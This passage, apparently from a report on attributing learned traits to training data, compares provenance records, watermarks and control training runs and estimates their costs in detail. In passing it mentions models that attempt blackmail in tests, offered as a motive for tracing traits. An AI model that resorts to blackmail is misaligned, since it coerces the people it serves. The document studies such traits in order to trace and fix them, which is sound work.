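A study of image generators points to a way to make such comparisons without training a separate control. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published it in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They found that single training examples matter less as the training set grows, which they call *attribution decay*. *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026) reports that with a large enough training set, Dai and Gifford could often remove every work by a given artist and still get almost the same picture.

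One test of this used a *diffusion ensemble*, a group of small image generators that produce a picture together, each trained on a different slice of the data. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain image, the researchers switch off every generator that trained on it. The remaining generators never trained on the image, so the comparison is exact for that ensemble. They also keep the same weights, so none of the difference comes from a new seed.

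For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford compared the original with the versions produced by removing different parts of the training data, one removal at a time, and measured the distance to the most different version. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, and this distance shrank steadily as the data grew, MIT reports. They found the same shrinkage when they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, so the ensemble design doesn't explain it. They also found it when they removed a fixed fraction of the data each time. If language models behave similarly, comparing a pair of small models could exaggerate how much one predecessor's share of the data matters in the full run.

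Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute a picture to any one training item if removing each item in turn changes nothing. This is reasonable for single images, but it doesn't rule out a whole source as the cause, for the same reason that deleting one batch at a time didn't rule out Alder as the cause of Cedar's proverbs.

Nobody yet knows whether attribution decay occurs in large language models, but a developer could try the ensemble method on them. The developer would need to divide the data by predecessor, which requires good provenance records, and confine everything Alder wrote or chose to certain parts of the ensemble. The parts could then generate text together by averaging their probabilities for each next token. Suppose four of the ten parts were trained on Alder's answers and give "Sorry" a probability of 0.44 as the first word, while the other six give it 0.04. The ensemble's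 probability is 0.20, and it drops to 0.04 when the developer switches off those four. Switching off four of the other parts instead would show how much of any change came from having a smaller ensemble.

Running ten full-sized models for every token would be very expensive. Ten LoRA add-ons to one pretrained model would be cheaper, but switching some off couldn't remove anything the shared model had learned from Alder in pretraining. Smaller parts might never develop a trait that a large model would. Each part would also need its own RL, because if the whole ensemble wrote the rollouts, parts that had never seen Alder's answers would learn from text that Alder had influenced.

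Different parts of the training data can counteract each other in a single model, and even a perfect ensemble would miss this effect. For example, Olmo's answers to prompts about the date counteracted the date confusion from Gemini's answers. If an ensemble kept the two sets of answers in separate parts, they couldn't interact during training, and the averaged model might still show that confusion. A developer would therefore have to compare small ensembles with single models retrained on the same data, trait by trait, before using an ensemble to explain an ordinary model.

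## What each practice costs and which questions it answers

Whether a company needs to save compute on control runs depends on how much the full-sized runs use. In a hypothetical pipeline much larger than Cedar's, a company pretrains a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then fine-tunes the model on ten million answers from predecessor models, a billion tokens in all, and finishes with RL on 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

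### Keeping the evidence

At 1 kilobyte per answer, the provenance records take 10 gigabytes. The rollouts take 4 terabytes at 4 bytes a token, or 8 terabytes if the company also stores each token's probability. A checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes a parameter. To resume training from it, the company also needs the optimiser's state, which commonly adds 12 bytes a parameter and brings the total to 1.4 terabytes.

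Google Cloud charges about 2 cents a month per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) for standard storage and 0.12 cents for archive storage, according to its *Cloud Storage pricing*.

| What the company keeps | Size | Standard, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million records | 10 GB | $2.20 | $0.13 |
| 100 million rollouts | 4 TB | $890 | $54 |
| One checkpoint, weights only | 200 GB | $45 | $2.70 |
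| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 1.4 TB | $310 | $19 |
| Pretraining text, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | $13,400 | $800 |

All of this costs less than $15,000 a year in standard storage, and most of that is for pretraining text that the company would probably keep anyway. Archive storage costs about $880 a year, plus about $3,000 each time someone reads everything back.

Storing each record as a separate file would be a mistake. Google Cloud charges 5 cents per thousand writes to its archive, so writing ten million files would cost $500, far more than storing them. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, Amazon bills an extra 40 kilobytes of metadata for every object in two of its archive classes, so 10 gigabytes of records split into ten million files would be billed as 410 gigabytes. Packing the records into a few hundred large files avoids both problems.

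### Marking the data

Watermarking adds very little computing time. Sander and colleagues measured at most 0.3% extra time per token for TextSeal, Meta's watermark, and 0.4 to 1.1% for SynthID-Text. Scanning a billion tokens from a supplier would take about two hours with their simplest detector and 32 hours on one GPU with a more sensitive one.

The effects on the text are harder to estimate. On two coding tests, TextSeal lowered the average score by about two points, mostly because the marked answers left out small formatting details such as an import line. Sander and colleagues consider this drop within the normal variation between seeds and keys. In another test, the marked answers used an average of 240 tokens of reasoning, compared with 207 for the unmarked ones. Sander and colleagues think this is probably chance too, but if it isn't, 16% more reasoning would add far more computation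 than the watermark itself does.

A watermark can also reduce how much data passes quality filters. When a teacher model wrote 5,000 maths solutions, 48% of the unmarked ones passed, compared with 47% of those marked with TextSeal and 40% of those marked with plain Gumbel-max. A company using Gumbel-max would need to generate a fifth more solutions to get the same amount of data.

### Training the controls

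Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Pretraining the example model therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An SFT control on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰, about 0.007% as many.

To convert operations into dollars, the company needs to know how many operations a chip performs per hour in practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version trained on its first 5.5 trillion tokens in 9.5 days on 512 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Including time lost to crashes, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, or 30% of the chip's theoretical maximum. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes 40%, which would make the cost estimates a quarter lower.

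The cost of a control depends on the price of a GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues assumed $2. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an H100 at $5.19 an hour in US regions before an update due in October 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since revised) gives the newer rate as $5.97. At $6, one SFT control costs about $3,300 and one pretraining control about $50 million, which doubles the pretraining bill.

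Testing the models adds to the cost. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), evaluation took about 29% of the combined computing time for training and evaluation. If the same holds for SFT, each tested control costs about $4,700. Evaluation can take a much larger share in small runs. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), fine-tuning a model with LoRA took 11 hours on one GPU, and evaluating it took 36 to 44 hours.

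The company also needs repeated runs. Assuming the same 4-point spread between seeds as earlier, detecting a 10-point effect takes four runs of each version, which cost about $38,000 in total. Detecting a 5-point effect takes 14 runs of each version and costs about $131,000, less than 0.3% of the cost of pretraining.

RL controls take far more compute because the model has to generate its rollouts again. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. For the example's trillion RL tokens, that comes to 8 × 10²³ operations, or 9% of the number used in pretraining.

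That figure understates the cost, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. Generation accounts for a quarter of those operations, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which it took from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time. The updates alone would cost about $3.3 million, so the whole run would cost $11 million if they take 30% of the time and $33 million if they take 10%. These shares come from systems in which the updates wait for the rollouts to finish, so a company that overlaps the two could pay less.

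A learned judge adds to the compute RL requires, and LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, doesn't reduce the total by much. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), LoRA saves at most 15% of the update computation and nothing on rollouts, since the full model still has to run.

An SFT control is cheap, but it only allows a comparison between models that have not yet been through RL. To find out whether a predecessor's answers still affect the finished model, the company has to put the control through RL as well, which costs $11 million or more.

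Small experiments cost far less. The independent researcher who repeated Google DeepMind's teacher swaps with open models paid about $3 to have Gemma 3 write 20,000 answers and $30 to train a 9-billion-parameter student on them, not counting filtering. Eight such training runs would cost $240. But a student that small may not develop the trait at all, as the blackmail tests showed.

### Costs that price lists leave out

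The largest cost of keeping records is probably engineering. If an engineer costs the company $300,000 a year, two months of work on the logging system costs $50,000, enough to store the records and rollouts for more than 50 years. The company can spread this cost over every later model that uses the system.

Privacy rules and contracts may limit what a company can keep. Prompts and rollouts can contain users' personal details, and a company that has promised to delete conversations after 30 days can't keep them for a future investigation. It can still keep the generator's version, the scores and a hash of the text, but it can't recover the text from the hash. Google Cloud bills each object in archive storage for at least a year, so archive storage is a poor fit for short retention periods. Chang and Zhu point out that two identical items can come with different usage rights if they have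 different sources, so a company without records may not know which items it has to delete.

Control runs can delay a release. Ettinger and colleagues needed about nine days for the SFT, preference training and RL of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, out of 56 days in all. Repeating those stages afterwards on the same cluster could delay the release by up to nine days. Running the controls at the same time would require more chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices have risen by 40%. However, Ettinger and colleagues ran each of these stages several times to choose settings such as the learning rate. A company that works this way can add a few controls to a batch it has already planned.

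### What the money buys

The prices below are for the example pipeline. The SFT control price covers four runs of each version, and the RL and pretraining prices are for a single run.

| Practice | Origin | Presence | Cause | Price | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and a manifest | Yes, for each item | Yes, for listed items | No | About $900 a year for storage, plus engineering | Which items mattered |
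| Watermark with a key per version | Yes, if the text is long enough | Yes, for a version's text as a whole | No | Up to about 1% more generation time; less varied text | What the marked text taught the model |
| SFT control | No | For a collection, with suitable test documents | Yes, for the SFT data it changes | $38,000 | Whether the effect survives RL |
| RL control | No | No | Yes, for the reward it changes | $11–33 million | Whether another seed would agree |
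| Pretraining control | No | For a collection, with suitable test documents | Yes, for the text it changes | $50 million | Whether another seed would agree |
| Waiting, with files kept | Only if someone kept records | Sometimes, with an earlier checkpoint | Suspects, which a later control can test | Under $15,000 a year, then the investigation | Anything that depends on a lost file |

Controls answer the presence question poorly for a single document but better for a collection. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with two versions of the small open model OLMo 2 1B. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to put into one version's training data. They then measured how much more probability that version assigned to each document than the other version did. With the threshold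 set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the basic test detected only 3.8% of the documents that had appeared once in the training data. But 13 pairs taken together were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

The matching was essential because the inserted data also made similar research papers more probable, even when neither version had trained on them in this stage. This increase was larger than the average effect of including a particular paper. Without matching, a company that compared the two models' probabilities could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on those papers.

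### What can wait

A company with a limited budget should consider which of these practices it could still carry out later. If nobody recorded which predecessor wrote an answer, the company can't reliably work it out afterward, and it can't add a watermark to text that a model has already trained on. But it can usually postpone a control run if it keeps the data, seeds, code and starting checkpoint.

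Banaei and colleagues made their comparison this way. Ai2 had trained and released OLMo 2 1B, along with the checkpoint and optimiser state from before its last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Banaei and colleagues used that last stage's seed to reconstruct the order of its 12.2 million chunks of text. They then trained a second version on the same sequence, replacing 24,081 chunks with their own documents and checking each replacement against a fixed manifest. Ai2's model served as the control, although Ai2 had not trained it for that purpose. By the formula above, the new run would cost about $2,000.

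They also tested how exact the control needed to be. With another of Ai2's runs as the control, trained on the same data in a different order, they needed 14 pairs of documents instead of 13. With only the checkpoint from before the stage, they needed 87. So, at least for this kind of test, a company that has lost the seed but still has the data can make nearly as good a control, while one that has kept only the old checkpoint would need far more pairs.

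Suppose a record costs *c* and the chance that someone will need to trace a trait is *q*. Keeping the record now, rather than waiting, is worthwhile if the answer it makes possible is worth more than *c*/*q*. For example, a logging system shared by ten models might cost $5,000 a model, plus $900 for a year's storage. If one model in ten develops a trait worth tracing, the records pay for themselves when they are worth at least $59,000 to an investigation. Finding out why a model attempts blackmail would justify that amount, but explaining a harmless habit such as overusing semicolons would not.

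For a control run that costs *K* now and *rK* later, waiting is cheaper on average if

*q*(*rK* + *D*) < *K*

where *D* is the harm that an early control would have prevented. Take the $38,000 SFT comparison, and suppose it costs twice as much later. With *q* at one in ten, waiting is cheaper unless *D* is more than about $300,000. In practice *D* would have to be larger still, because an early control prevents harm only if the company happened to withhold the right predecessor's data. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for control runs than for records. It weakens when a trait could do serious damage before anyone notices it.

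### When later is too late

Some control runs become impossible or much less useful if the company waits. The predecessor may no longer be available, or its provider may have put new weights behind the same name. The company can still delete the predecessor's answers from the training data or replace them with another model's, but it can't generate a fresh batch from the predecessor to see whether the trait returns. If the company owns the weights, it can keep them for a few dollars a year. If it rented the model, its best protection is to generate and store extra answers while it can.

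New hardware can also change the result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the type and number of chips. These small differences can grow over thousands of updates, so the same data and seed may not produce the same model. Banaei and colleagues could largely cancel such differences by comparing each inserted document with its partner under the same two models. A trait such as apologising has no such partner, so the company may have to retrain both versions on the new chips, which is one reason a later comparison could cost twice as much.

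To train a new branch of an RL run, the company needs the same reward model, tools and practice tasks, as well as the checkpoint and optimiser state. If the model searched the live web during training, those pages will have changed. The company can save the old rollouts cheaply, but replaying them does not replace training a new branch.

Even a perfect control may come too late to help the next model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the source of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, and the mentions rose again with that model even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A company that trains a successor every few months may therefore need an early control for any model whose outputs it plans to reuse straight away.

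### Plans for three budgets

With $50,000, the company should spend almost everything on engineering: a logging system, fixed manifests and a checkpoint saved before each stage. It can give each of its own models a watermark key if its generation software supports one, but it shouldn't train any full-sized control models in advance. The company can then answer most questions about origin and leave questions about cause for later. It could also afford a few $30 experiments with small student models.

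With $400,000, a developer can add early SFT controls for the predecessor that contributed the most data, especially if it shares a base model with the successor. Four versions would be enough: one with the full data, one with that predecessor's answers deleted, one with them replaced, and one with the same number of random answers deleted. Four runs of each cost about $75,000. That leaves enough for two later investigations with 14 runs of each version, which could detect effects of about 5 points. Saving the money for later suspicions is probably better than training controls for every predecessor now. However, all these comparisons stop before RL.

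With $10 million, a company would probably do better to train short RL branches than a full-sized control for RL or pretraining. The money wouldn't quite cover a single RL run even at the low estimate, and one run of each version isn't enough to distinguish a small effect from chance. Starting from a checkpoint with a tenth of the RL still to go, the company could train four branches with a suspect reward and four without it for about $9 million at the low estimate. At the high estimate, the same money would pay for only two or three branches. In either case, the branches might not show an effect that had built up earlier in the run.

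The company could also test the influence of pretraining text by training ten pairs of 3-billion-parameter models, each model on 300 billion tokens, for about $600,000. Together with the $400,000 plan, this would use up the budget. If the small pairs show an effect, the company will know which text to examine before it considers spending $50 million on a full-sized control.
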